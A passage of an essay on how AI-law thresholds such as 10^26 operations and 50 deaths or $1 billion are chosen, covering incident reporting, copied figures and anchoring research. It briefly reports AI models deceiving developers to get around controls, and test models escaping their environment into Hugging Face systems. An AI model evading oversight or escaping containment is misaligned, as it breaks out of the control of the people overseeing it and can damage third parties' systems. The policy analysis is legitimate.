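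The decline is easier to judge. Imagine an identical county that escaped the latest flood. Just after the flood, the flooded county's estimate is 9/51 and the other's is 8/51. After nine quiet years they have fallen to 9/60 and 8/60, but the flooded county's is still an eighth higher, as it was at the start. Later floods would narrow the gap only slowly. People who used the whole record would therefore keep buying more insurance than people in the other county, but the homeowners in the study eventually stopped doing so.

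Gallagher tested this with a model, similar to the gamma-Poisson model, that records whether each year had a flood. When the model gave every flood since 1958 equal weight, it generally predicted too small a jump in purchases and too slow a decline. It fit much better when older floods counted for less, as if homeowners learned from each flood and then gradually forgot it. Gallagher acknowledges that availability would produce the same pattern. People moving house would also produce it, if new residents know only about the floods since they arrived. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers, but counties with high migration showed no clear difference.

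Homeowners also did badly on the publicity part of the test. In communities that had not flooded but shared a local television market with one that had, purchases rose by about 3%, a third of the increase in the flooded places. Within a television market, distance from the flood made no difference. People also did not respond more when the flooded county had a flood history like their own, although such a flood should have been better evidence of their own risk. A nearby flood in a different television market, which is about the closest these data come to a near miss without publicity, had little effect except in the very nearest county.

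These results are a problem for the learning view, but they don't show that people overreact to new evidence. Gallagher (2014), summarizing the work, contrasts the floods with a cluster of cancer cases that occurred within three years. People's reactions to the cancer cases fit a model in which they used all the evidence. People may learn fairly well from recent events but have trouble remembering old ones.

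Forgetting past floods is a mistake because a community's flood risk stays roughly constant, as Gallagher assumed. AI systems change much faster. An accident with a model from five years ago may reveal little about today's models, in which case officials should give it less weight. This is an inference from the flood study, which did not concern AI. But officials who discount an old accident because models have changed will behave much like officials who have forgotten it.

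### Who counts the incidents

Careful updating doesn't correct the estimates of people who hear only about the incidents that make the news. Suppose that in one year robots run by AI cause ten injuries, AI systems wrongly cut off 90 people's benefits, and newspapers report nine cases of each. An official who relies on those reports and applies the gamma-Poisson model correctly will conclude that the two harms are equally common. An availability cascade would make this error worse, because hearing about one incident fifty times can feel like hearing about several.

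The obvious remedy is to collect incidents systematically, whether or not they are newsworthy. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes FAA and NASA databases of near misses as well as accidents. Regulators could learn from the loose screws and the open hole because somebody had reported them.

AI has databases too, but the best-known ones depend heavily on the press. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, both find their incidents in news articles. Filing fifty articles under one incident can correct for repetition, but it can't recover the 81 benefit cases that no newspaper reported. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, use different definitions, so researchers can't simply add the databases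 together.

Legal duties to report could fill some of the gaps. The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and a draft of the Act's accompanying code of practice also asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI that deal with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Most of the incidents covered by California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. But developers must also report when a model, outside a test, deceives them to get around their controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This duty can cover near misses because it applies even if nobody is hurt.

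Near misses are not a standard part of these duties. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares countries using separate criteria for whether the law requires incident reports and whether reporting explicitly covers near misses, so a country can meet the first but not the second. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations should make near misses easy to report and treat them as data about the health of a system rather than as anecdotes. Companies have a reason not to report if doing so could help somebody sue them. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore favours following aviation in keeping reporting separate from liability and having independent investigators.

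*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting incident reports does not in itself produce learning or reduce risk. When a new reporting duty takes effect, the number of recorded incidents will probably jump even if AI is no more dangerous than the year before. Officials also need a measure of AI use to divide the count by. Aviation regulators use flight hours, but AI has no obvious equivalent. If incidents double while the use of AI triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third, but an official who counts incidents per year will think the danger has doubled.

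## The view that thresholds copy earlier numbers: the record in AI law

On the copying view, incidents mostly don't move thresholds. The distortion view and the learning view both assume that they do, but disagree about how well officials react. People drafting an AI law need a number, and they can easily take one from an earlier bill, base it on the size of the largest model on the market, or settle on a round figure that both sides of a negotiation accept. A frightening event might lead a legislature to take up the subject without affecting the numbers it chooses.

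This view is easier to test than the other two because laws and drafts are public. If drafters copy from earlier rules, the same figures will appear in law after law, often with the same peculiar wording around them, even when the technology has changed. If drafters fit figures to the latest models, thresholds will rise as models grow. If vivid cases matter most, the figures should change soon after incidents.

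### How 10^26 outlived its executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order gives no reason for either figure. Both were provisional, and the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace them.

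The largest model known at the time was probably OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI kept the model's training compute secret, but outside researchers estimate it at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. As far as anyone outside the companies could tell, the order covered no existing language model and would first apply to models a generation or two later.

Six weeks after the order, negotiators in Brussels agreed on the EU's AI Act, which set a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. GPT-4 had used about twice that much. The European Commission was unusually open about fitting the threshold to products already on sale. It explained that the figure captured the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough.

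A factor of ten looks like a disagreement about danger, but it may only be a disagreement about timing. The Europeans put their threshold just below GPT-4, to cover the best existing models. The Americans put theirs above it, perhaps to get notice of the next ones. (The American motive is an inference from the estimated size of GPT-4.)

The reason given for the EU's other compute threshold could also have supported a figure ten times lower. The AI Act puts lighter duties on all general-purpose models, and this threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission set it at 10^23 operations, on the grounds that it takes roughly that much to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the Act's preamble already treated a billion of them as a sign of generality.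 By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so 10^23 operations are enough for 10^23 / (6 × 10^9), or about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission's draft three months earlier had proposed 10^22, which is enough for about 1.7 trillion tokens, also a large amount of data.

It is probably a coincidence that the American threshold for biological models is also 10^23. Drafters nearly always use powers of ten, and only a handful are plausible, so unrelated rules will often agree. Wording is better evidence of copying. AI developers usually count only floating-point operations, which are arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, and the EU's Act mentions no others. But the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" from Biden's executive order appears with 10^26 in California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed, and in SB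 53 a year later. New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2025, also uses 10^26 and gives the same two kinds of operation as examples. The Commerce Department also used 10^26 in a proposed reporting rule in 2024 and in an export rule for trained models in January 2025.

President Trump revoked Biden's order later that month, and in May the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the export rule. The states kept the threshold of 10^26 operations anyway, though by then the largest models had passed it. Outside estimates suggest that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. In October 2023, the threshold was about five times the training compute of the largest known model. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, it was about a fifth of the largest model's. Keeping the original margin would have required a threshold of about 2.5 × 10^27. Because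 the states did not raise the figure as models grew, a threshold meant to give early warning about future models now applied to existing ones.

Bargaining changed the conditions attached to the 10^26 threshold more than the number itself. Opponents of SB 1047 objected that computing gets cheaper every year, so the bill would eventually reach startups and universities. The bill's supporters amended it to cover only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, and the first version of the RAISE Act had the same condition. SB 53 instead applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

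### Capable models under the threshold

When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" and warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models. Fifteen months later, the company disclosed that the threshold missed most of its recent models.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, released data on the company's training after OpenAI's chief scientist had published similar data. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes to Kaplan the statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, adds that many used considerably fewer, and that the count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which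 models learn to carry out tasks. A commenter there points out that the statement covers only most models, so the largest may still be above the threshold.

A compute threshold works only while dangerous capabilities need a lot of compute. Suppose that each year researchers find ways to train equally capable models with a third of the previous year's compute. A capability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below even the European threshold. Without any amendment, the rule would no longer cover the models it was written for. A law can still apply to a company that has trained one larger model, but SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of models above the threshold, so it does much less to address risks from the company's smaller ones.

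Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* warns that a compute threshold may miss small models with harmful capabilities and overwhelm evaluators with large, benign ones.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also commented on what the disclosure means for regulation, as summarized in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish argues that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up further as AI takes on more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. McCandlish also thinks outsiders have generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses. That makes it hard to fit thresholds to the latest models, because companies usually keep the real figures secret and drafters have to rely on outsiders' estimates. The 2023 estimates for GPT-4 may still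 have been right, but legislators had no good way to check them.

McCandlish supported the case for a lower threshold with a recent incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke out of their test environment and into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left this incident outside regulation. OpenAI disclosed it to the European Commission's AI Office, and LawAI contrasts this with assessments suggesting that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. The lower European compute threshold could partly explain this difference, although the reporting duties also differ in other ways.

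The break-in is a vivid case, but it cannot have produced the tenfold lower threshold, because Anthropic (2026) had already proposed 10^25 in June, the month before. The proposal appeared in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations to governments. It covers developers that exceed 10^25 operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic says it based the proposal on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires. The break-in gave Anthropic a better argument for a number it already favored. Europe had been using the same number since 2023, which may or may not be why Anthropic chose it.

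The proposal is not obviously self-serving, because McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so would have more models between the two figures. Anthropic also recommends that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense.

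Other researchers have argued for raising compute thresholds instead. The research group Epoch AI projected how many models will pass various fixed thresholds and concluded that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of them or raise the threshold over time. This is compatible with the argument for lowering thresholds, because more models pass any given figure as companies buy more chips, while a growing number of dangerous models stay under it as algorithms improve. A regulator who raises the threshold to keep the workload manageable will miss more of the efficient models, and one who lowers it will have to examine more harmless ones. Since there are good arguments for both changes, leaving the threshold at 10^26 may be the easiest option to agree on.

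The survey by Schuett and colleagues showed that experts have no agreed alternative to copying earlier numbers. One of the nine justifications it offered for compute thresholds was basing them on the compute used to train existing models. The experts widely agreed that a compute threshold should not by itself determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable. Some worried that developers could game the threshold or that it would quickly become ineffective.

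### From $500 million to 50 people

Harm thresholds have a shorter history. California's SB 1047 would have covered "mass casualties" from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would also have covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes for a person. The bill gave no number for mass casualties.

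SB 53 replaced the phrase with a count of people and doubled the dollar figure. The first version of New York's RAISE Act set its threshold at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion. This was much like SB 53's early draft, and the wording about damage to "rights in money or property" was almost identical. The two legislatures are unlikely to have come up with that wording independently, so probably either one copied the other or both worked from the same source.

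By the time SB 53 passed, its threshold had fallen to 50 people. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble SB 53, and the amended version uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Hochul presented the match as an advantage because it gave the two states a unified benchmark. A company that operates in both states can write one safety framework instead of two, and lobbyists have one fewer provision to dispute. Copying a number for these reasons is sensible if the original number was well chosen.

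Copying cannot explain where the original number came from. It also cannot explain why California moved from 100 people to 50, since the obvious number to copy was the one in the bill's earlier draft. Doubling $500 million to $1 billion and halving 100 to 50 would be expected from people bargaining in round figures. The two changes also have opposite effects, because a higher dollar threshold makes a law narrower and a lower count of people makes it broader. SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general sue developers over the harms, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish plans and report incidents. Because SB 53 is milder, legislators could have had it cover smaller losses, but the dollar threshold rose.

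A billion dollars may also have been a convenient cutoff for a disaster. For decades, a US government agency listed weather disasters that cost at least that much, and newspapers quoted the list every year.

If a memorable disaster supplied one of these figures, it probably did so at this stage, before there was a Californian law to copy. A bill analysis or hearing showing that a legislator took 50 deaths or $1 billion from a particular event would be strong evidence against the copying view. It would also make copying more worrying, because New York would have copied any distortion in California's figures without reacting to the event itself.

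### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Anthropic had to defend the Californian figures in public after Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that the company was circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model from release or use, but only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

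The reaction was hostile, and Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic, long seen as promoting safety, as on the defensive. Critics usually compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft much weaker. Under the draft, the court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

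Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied on social media that the risk threshold came directly from existing standards in California law, and that it would not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other powers. But Cimino also thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that the national standard would be as strong as possible. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply.

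A representative of the organisation that wrote the draft said its figures came from an earlier law, which is very direct evidence for the copying view. The explanation also fits Anthropic's June framework, published before the dispute, which recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's. It was a convenient explanation, because it let the company share responsibility for an unpopular number with California. But the draft's definition, which Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes, is close enough to SB 53's that there is little reason to doubt the explanation.

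Anthropic's draft uses the same figures as SB 53 for a different purpose. In SB 53, they determine which dangers a large developer must plan for and write about. If the threshold is somewhat too high, a company's published framework omits some medium-sized disasters. In Anthropic's draft, the figures help determine whether the government can stop a model before it hurts anyone. If officials had good evidence that a model was about to help somebody poison 40 people, they could not get a blocking order under the draft unless more than $1 billion of damage was also at stake. A number that is reasonable for a paperwork duty can be a bad one for an emergency power, and citing its source doesn't show that it suits the new purpose.

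Lower figures alone would not have satisfied the critics. In an earlier post that Novara Media quotes, Mowshowitz called the bar for intervention "absurdly high", but that bar also required officials to show that the threat was imminent and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. Even with a threshold of ten people, they would still have to prove both in court.

The figures also lost some of their conditions as people repeated them. The draft refers to serious injury and to damage to property. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg report, refers instead to a model "killing or injuring more than 50 people" or causing over $1 billion in "damages". That wording would include minor injuries and, on a natural reading, lost business. The numbers are easier to remember than the words that define what they measure. A law drafted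 from the summary would have the same numbers but a much broader threshold.

Mowshowitz and Hashim wrote after the Hugging Face break-in and several other incidents, and both thought the incidents strengthened the case for a tougher law. Their reasons don't fully match either the distortion view or the learning view. Mowshowitz described the thresholds as a compromise between worried people, who want them lower, and industry, which wants them higher. He wrote that complaints that they were too high had been "equally valid before", but that the balance of power had since changed and there were now "worked examples" such as Hugging Face to argue from. Hashim also noted that the FRONTIER Act dated from a time when AI safety got much less political attention, and wanted federal bills to become stronger now that circumstances had changed.

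On this account, incidents affect thresholds by strengthening one side in a negotiation. This can happen without anyone misjudging a probability or learning much about one, although the worked examples could also teach people something. An alarming break-in can kill no one and destroy little property, and so fall below a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. That would be a good reason to reconsider what the threshold measures, but a weaker reason to change 50 to 25.

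The incidents had not changed the draft's harm figures by the time it leaked. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was still circulating it in September, two months after the break-in, with figures that California had settled on a year earlier. After days of criticism, Cimino suggested that it was time to re-evaluate them, but the company's firmest promise of a rewrite was for the part of the bill that would override state laws. One draft by one company is limited evidence, and Anthropic had commercial reasons not to want a lower threshold, but the result is what the copying view predicts.

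Mowshowitz also objected to Anthropic offering such a draft as "a template or anchor" for legislators. The final figures could be pulled towards the draft's even if nobody involved thinks the draft's are well chosen.

### Damage per death

If drafters had used a shared method to set their harm thresholds, the amount of damage treated as equal to one victim should be roughly the same in every definition. SB 53's rate of $20 million per person, for instance, should be close to the rates in the other definitions.

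Researchers and companies have their own definitions. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes a way for outsiders to grade company frameworks, defines catastrophic risks as those that can result in 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, a ratio of $10 million per death. In a footnote, it calls this "a somewhat arbitrary threshold" and says it is in line with definitions used by others. One of its two examples is Anthropic's 2023 safety framework, which gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes severe harm in nearly the same words.

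| Definition | People | Damage | Damage per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's study of expert opinion | 1,000,000 deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Early draft of SB 53; first version of the RAISE Act | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus question on AI malfunctions | 100 deaths | $1 billion | $10 million |
| *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* | 10,000 deaths | $100 billion | $10 million |
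| SB 53; amended RAISE Act; Anthropic's draft bill | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Anthropic's 2023 and OpenAI's 2025 frameworks | "thousands" | "hundreds of billions" | very roughly $100 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute's survey | 50 deaths | $100 billion | $2 billion |

SB 1047 is missing because it gives no number for "mass casualties" by which to divide its $500 million. The companies' figure is only a rough guide. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion to $900 billion, the result could be anywhere from $22 million to $450 million.

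The highest rate in the table is 20,000 times the lowest, almost entirely because the counts of people differ. Three of the definitions pair the same $100 billion with 50, 10,000 and a million deaths, respectively. It looks as though the authors chose round numbers of people and dollars separately, without considering what one implied about the other.

The figure of $10 million per person appears three times. The early SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which share a row, also have a matching phrase about rights in money or property, which points to a common source. For the others, the matching figure is only weak evidence of one, because dividing $1 billion or $100 billion by 100 or 10,000 people gives $10 million in two of the four possible combinations.

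Some of the differences between thresholds have good explanations. A survey question about distant catastrophes doesn't need to match a law about safety plans. Death counts and dollar figures may also be meant to catch different events. A death count suits biological weapons, and a dollar figure suits cyberattacks, which can cause huge financial losses without killing anyone. An author who treats them as separate tests has no reason to make them equivalent.

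The definitions also count different kinds of damage. In the invented port stoppage, property damage was $100 million of a $1.4 billion total loss, or one-fourteenth. If that ratio were typical, SB 53's $1 billion in property damage would correspond to a total loss of $14 billion, and its rate would rise from $20 million to $280 million per person. The ratio surely varies a great deal between a cyberattack and an explosion, but an adjustment this large makes the difference between $10 million and $20 million relatively unimportant.

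The spread is therefore good evidence that the drafters didn't share a single method, but poor evidence of how they chose their figures. It can't show whether a vivid case supplied any of them, because a drafter who remembered an accident that killed about 50 people would have written the same number as one who simply wanted half of 100.

The change within SB 53 is more informative, because it happened inside one bill with one purpose. California cut the number of people in the threshold from 100 to 50 but left the damage figure at $1 billion, which doubled the damage that the bill treated as equal to one victim. The early draft's figures could have come from a calculation. US agencies that weigh the costs of safety rules put a dollar value on preventing a death, and the Department of Transportation's was about $13 million in 2024. At that value, 100 deaths come to $1.3 billion, which rounds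 to $1 billion. The match is loose, because the draft also counted serious injuries, which the department values at less than deaths. For 50 deaths, the same method gives $650 million. California may have decided to value a life twice as highly as before, but it is more likely that nobody recalculated the damage figure for 50 people.

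## Does anchoring affect experts who have real information?

On the copying view, an old figure might survive partly because it anchors everyone who tries to replace it. The $1 billion in SB 53 may have survived in part this way, by keeping every alternative California's legislators considered close to it. To judge that possibility, it helps to know how far a number can pull people who understand their subject. The same question separates the distortion view, which assumes that an incident's cost moves experts further than it should, from the learning view, which assumes that they take only the information from it.

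### How far a number pulls

In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, Tversky and Kahneman first asked people whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the share. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the anchoring effect.

The anchoring index expresses this pull as a fraction. It divides the gap between two groups' answers by the gap between their anchors. The wheel's anchors of 10 and 65 led to median estimates of 25 and 45, so the index is:

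(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 = 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. Suppose two otherwise identical committees each set a harm threshold after discussing a different AI accident, one that cost $400 million and one that cost $1.4 billion. At an index of 0.36, their thresholds would differ by $360 million.

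Psychologists more often report a standardised effect size, such as Cohen's *d* or the very similar Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. It is useful for comparing experiments, but it doesn't show how far a threshold would move. An effect of 0.8 is a shift of $400 million if officials' preferred thresholds have a typical spread of $500 million, but only $20 million if the spread is $25 million.

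People can also anchor on numbers they work out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Officials who estimate the cost of an AI disaster by first adding up the most obvious losses could similarly stop too low.

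A figure in a question can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to name values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, that they thought had only a one-in-ten chance of being too high, or of being too low. A second group saw the typical answers and judged the odds that each was too high or too low. To match the first group, they should have said about 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1. An official's estimate of the chance of a $1 billion AI accident may therefore depend on whether the question supplies the $1 billion figure. The same problem arises with estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction.

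### Why people end up near the anchor

Whether expertise should protect people from anchoring depends on its cause, which psychologists still disagree about. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start at the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. In a later version, people stop at the first value that seems plausible. Somebody who finds any threshold from $300 million to $900 million reasonable would come down from $1.4 billion and stop at $900 million, or go up from $100 million and stop at $300 million. If this is right, experts should anchor less because they have a narrower range of plausible values, and people in a hurry should anchor more.

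Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested whether time pressure increases anchoring, as the model predicts, and found no increase in any of four experiments with 898 people in total. One experiment was a weak test, because participants with a time limit answered faster but hardly felt more rushed. In another, the limit cut the average response time from about ten seconds to four, and anchoring was about as strong as without the limit.

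Falk Lieder and colleagues (2018) kept the idea of adjustment but argued that stopping early can be a rational use of limited thinking time. In a simplified version of their argument, a committee starts $1 billion away from the threshold it would choose if it could deliberate forever, and each hour of discussion halves the remaining distance. The first hour brings it $500 million closer, the second $250 million, the third $125 million and the fourth about $63 million. If the committee values an hour of its time as much as getting $100 million closer, it should stop after three hours, when it is still $125 million away. If it values an hour as much as getting $300 million closer, it should stop after one hour, when it is still $500 million away.

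The model predicts more anchoring when people have more to lose by taking time, and less when mistakes are more serious. Lieder and colleagues found that people relied more on anchors when they had more to lose by taking time, though Röseler and colleagues object that the task was too different from the usual ones to be sure that the effect was anchoring. A bad AI law is a serious mistake, so under the model a committee should spend a long time adjusting away from its anchor, but it might not if it had to vote within days.

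Another theory, which Röseler and colleagues say later experiments have falsified, is that an anchor changes which evidence comes to mind. A judge who considers whether a shoplifter deserves nine months in prison would think of reasons for nine months, and still have them in mind when choosing the sentence. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack found some support for this in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), where incriminating arguments came to mind more easily for people who had seen a high sentencing demand. If this theory is right, expertise might not help much, because an expert can think of good reasons for many different numbers.

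An anchor might also change which numbers seem large but not how people view a case. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, compares this to an adult who looks small beside an elephant and large beside a cat. After considering whether the average textbook costs more than $7,000, people may find $150 too low. If anchoring works like this, a headline figure could change the number in a harm threshold without changing anyone's opinion of how dangerous AI is.

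Mock lawsuits give mixed evidence on whether a plaintiff's demand changes what people believe about the case or only their sense of what counts as a large sum. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) notes that some research suggests people award more when the plaintiff demands more, without thinking that the plaintiff suffered worse harm. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reports that a higher demand also made people think it more likely that the defendant had caused the injury.

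Finally, people may treat the anchor as a hint. If a prosecutor asks for nine months, a judge can reasonably infer that nine months is not absurd, and moving towards it could be sensible. If this explains the effect, it should disappear when people know the number is random.

### Estate agents and loaded dice

In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents and business students to value a house that was for sale. Everyone toured the house and received a packet of information about it. The packets differed only in the listing price and the figures that depended on it. The agents' valuations moved with the listing price almost as much as the students' did, although the agents mostly denied that it had influenced them.

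The price was a plausible hint, since sellers usually know something about their house's value. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tried to remove any such hint. They gave practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of 13 years' experience, the file of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The file contained a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and participants read in the instructions that this number was random. They said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. Those who saw the higher number chose longer sentences.

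Some participants may not have believed the number was random, so in another experiment people produced it themselves by throwing dice, which were loaded to give three or nine. These participants were junior lawyers with some courtroom experience, though they are often described as judges. Most of them (79%) said the result was irrelevant to their decision, yet those who threw nine gave sentences about two and a half months longer than those who threw three.

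| Participants | Anchors | Typical answers | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's wheel | 10% and 65% | 25% and 45% | 0.36 |
| Estate agents, 1987 | $65,900 and $83,900 | $67,800 and $75,200 | 0.41 |
| Business students, 1987 | $65,900 and $83,900 | $63,600 and $72,200 | 0.48 |
| Junior lawyers with loaded dice | 3 and 9 months | 5.3 and 7.8 months | 0.42 |

The experts' anchoring indices are no lower than the one for the wheel of fortune, although the comparison is a bit rough because the tasks differ so much. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* (Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues, 2019), a later field experiment, found an index of 0.67 for estate agents and 0.86 for students. The agents were less affected than the students, but their estimates still shifted by two-thirds of the gap between the anchors.

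The courtroom experiments were small. Bystranowski and colleagues list 39 participants and an effect size of 0.71 for the experiment with judges and prosecutors, and 52 participants and an effect size of 0.80 for the one with dice. The uncertainty range for the first result runs from almost no effect to twice the estimate. The exact figures are therefore not a reliable measure of how far anchors move experts.

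Real markets can also correct much of the effect of anchoring. In more than 14,000 home sales, overpricing an average home by 10% to 20% was associated with a sale price only $117 to $163 higher. Buyers can compare one house with others and walk away. Legislators choosing an AI harm threshold can look up comparable figures only in other legislatures' laws.

A larger experiment came closer to a real courtroom, where judges hear two competing numbers. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, gave 475 German law students a manslaughter file with police, medical and witness reports. The prosecution demanded either 105 or 153 months and the defence either 27 or 75. The students were not asked whether a demand was too high or too low. Both sides' demands influenced the sentences, but the order of the demands made no difference. The results fit best with some students following the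 prosecution and others the defence.

Imhoff and Nickolaus acknowledge that the students may have reasonably treated the demands as clues. Legislators might do the same when they hear one figure from an AI company and another from a safety group. If they settle on a figure in between, we can't tell from that figure alone whether they anchored on both or decided that each side knows something.

### Legal limits as anchors

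A published threshold could itself become an anchor. The closest evidence for this is research on damage caps, which are legal maximums on what a court can award. Englich describes a 1995 study by Hinsz and Indahl in which limits increased awards, even though a cap is supposed to only reduce the awards above it. In a 1999 study of punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, high caps made awards both larger and more variable than they were with no cap.

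Anchoring also affects judges. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) ran experiments with more than 600 trial judges in three countries and found that judges awarded more compensation when they knew about a cap. For this experiment, Bystranowski and colleagues list effects of 0.46 for 112 participants in Canada and 0.95 for 58 in the United States. Across all the research they found on caps, the average effect was 0.99, one of the largest for any type of legal anchor, but it is based on only five results and has an uncertainty range of 0.11 to 1.87.

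A cap may also inform judges, who could reasonably conclude from it that legislators consider awards of that size normal in serious cases. That explanation is harder to apply to another of Rachlinski and colleagues' results, in which judges were influenced when a plaintiff mentioned an award from a television court show. Judges also gave shorter sentences when they had to express them in months rather than years.

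The direction of anchoring may depend on whether the law sets a minimum or a maximum sentence. Isaacs (2011), in *Baseline Framing in Sentencing*, argues that judges will give sentences that are too low if they start from a legal minimum and too high if they start from a maximum. If the law describes a typical sentence, too many sentences will cluster around it.

A harm threshold in an AI law works more like a minimum, because duties begin at that level of harm. Suppose a company would have planned for any accident costing more than $200 million. After SB 53, its staff may come to see $1 billion as the point where an accident becomes serious, and plan for nothing smaller. The law would have loosened the company's own threshold, even though it allows companies to be stricter. This is an inference from research on sentencing and damages, and no study has tested it on AI companies. A company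 might also match the law because that is cheaper.

### Which results hold up

The newest large review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, is a meta-analysis that pools 2,601 results from earlier experiments. It finds an average effect of 0.825, which remains large after correcting for journals' preference for positive findings. With an effect this size, the typical person who sees a high anchor gives a higher answer than about 80% of those who see a low one.

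About 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average leaves out a lot. Anchors tend to have less influence, or none, when they are random, when they measure something different from the quantity in question, or when people merely come across them. Effects also tend to be smaller when experiments pay people for accurate answers or use techniques to reduce bias.

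These patterns come from comparing experiments that differ in many ways at once. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* deliberately varied the conditions in a new experiment with 1,968 participants. Less informative anchors again had weaker effects, which supports the idea that people partly treat anchors as hints. More extreme anchors and mental distraction strengthened the effect. Incentives made little or no difference, as Tversky and Kahneman had found.

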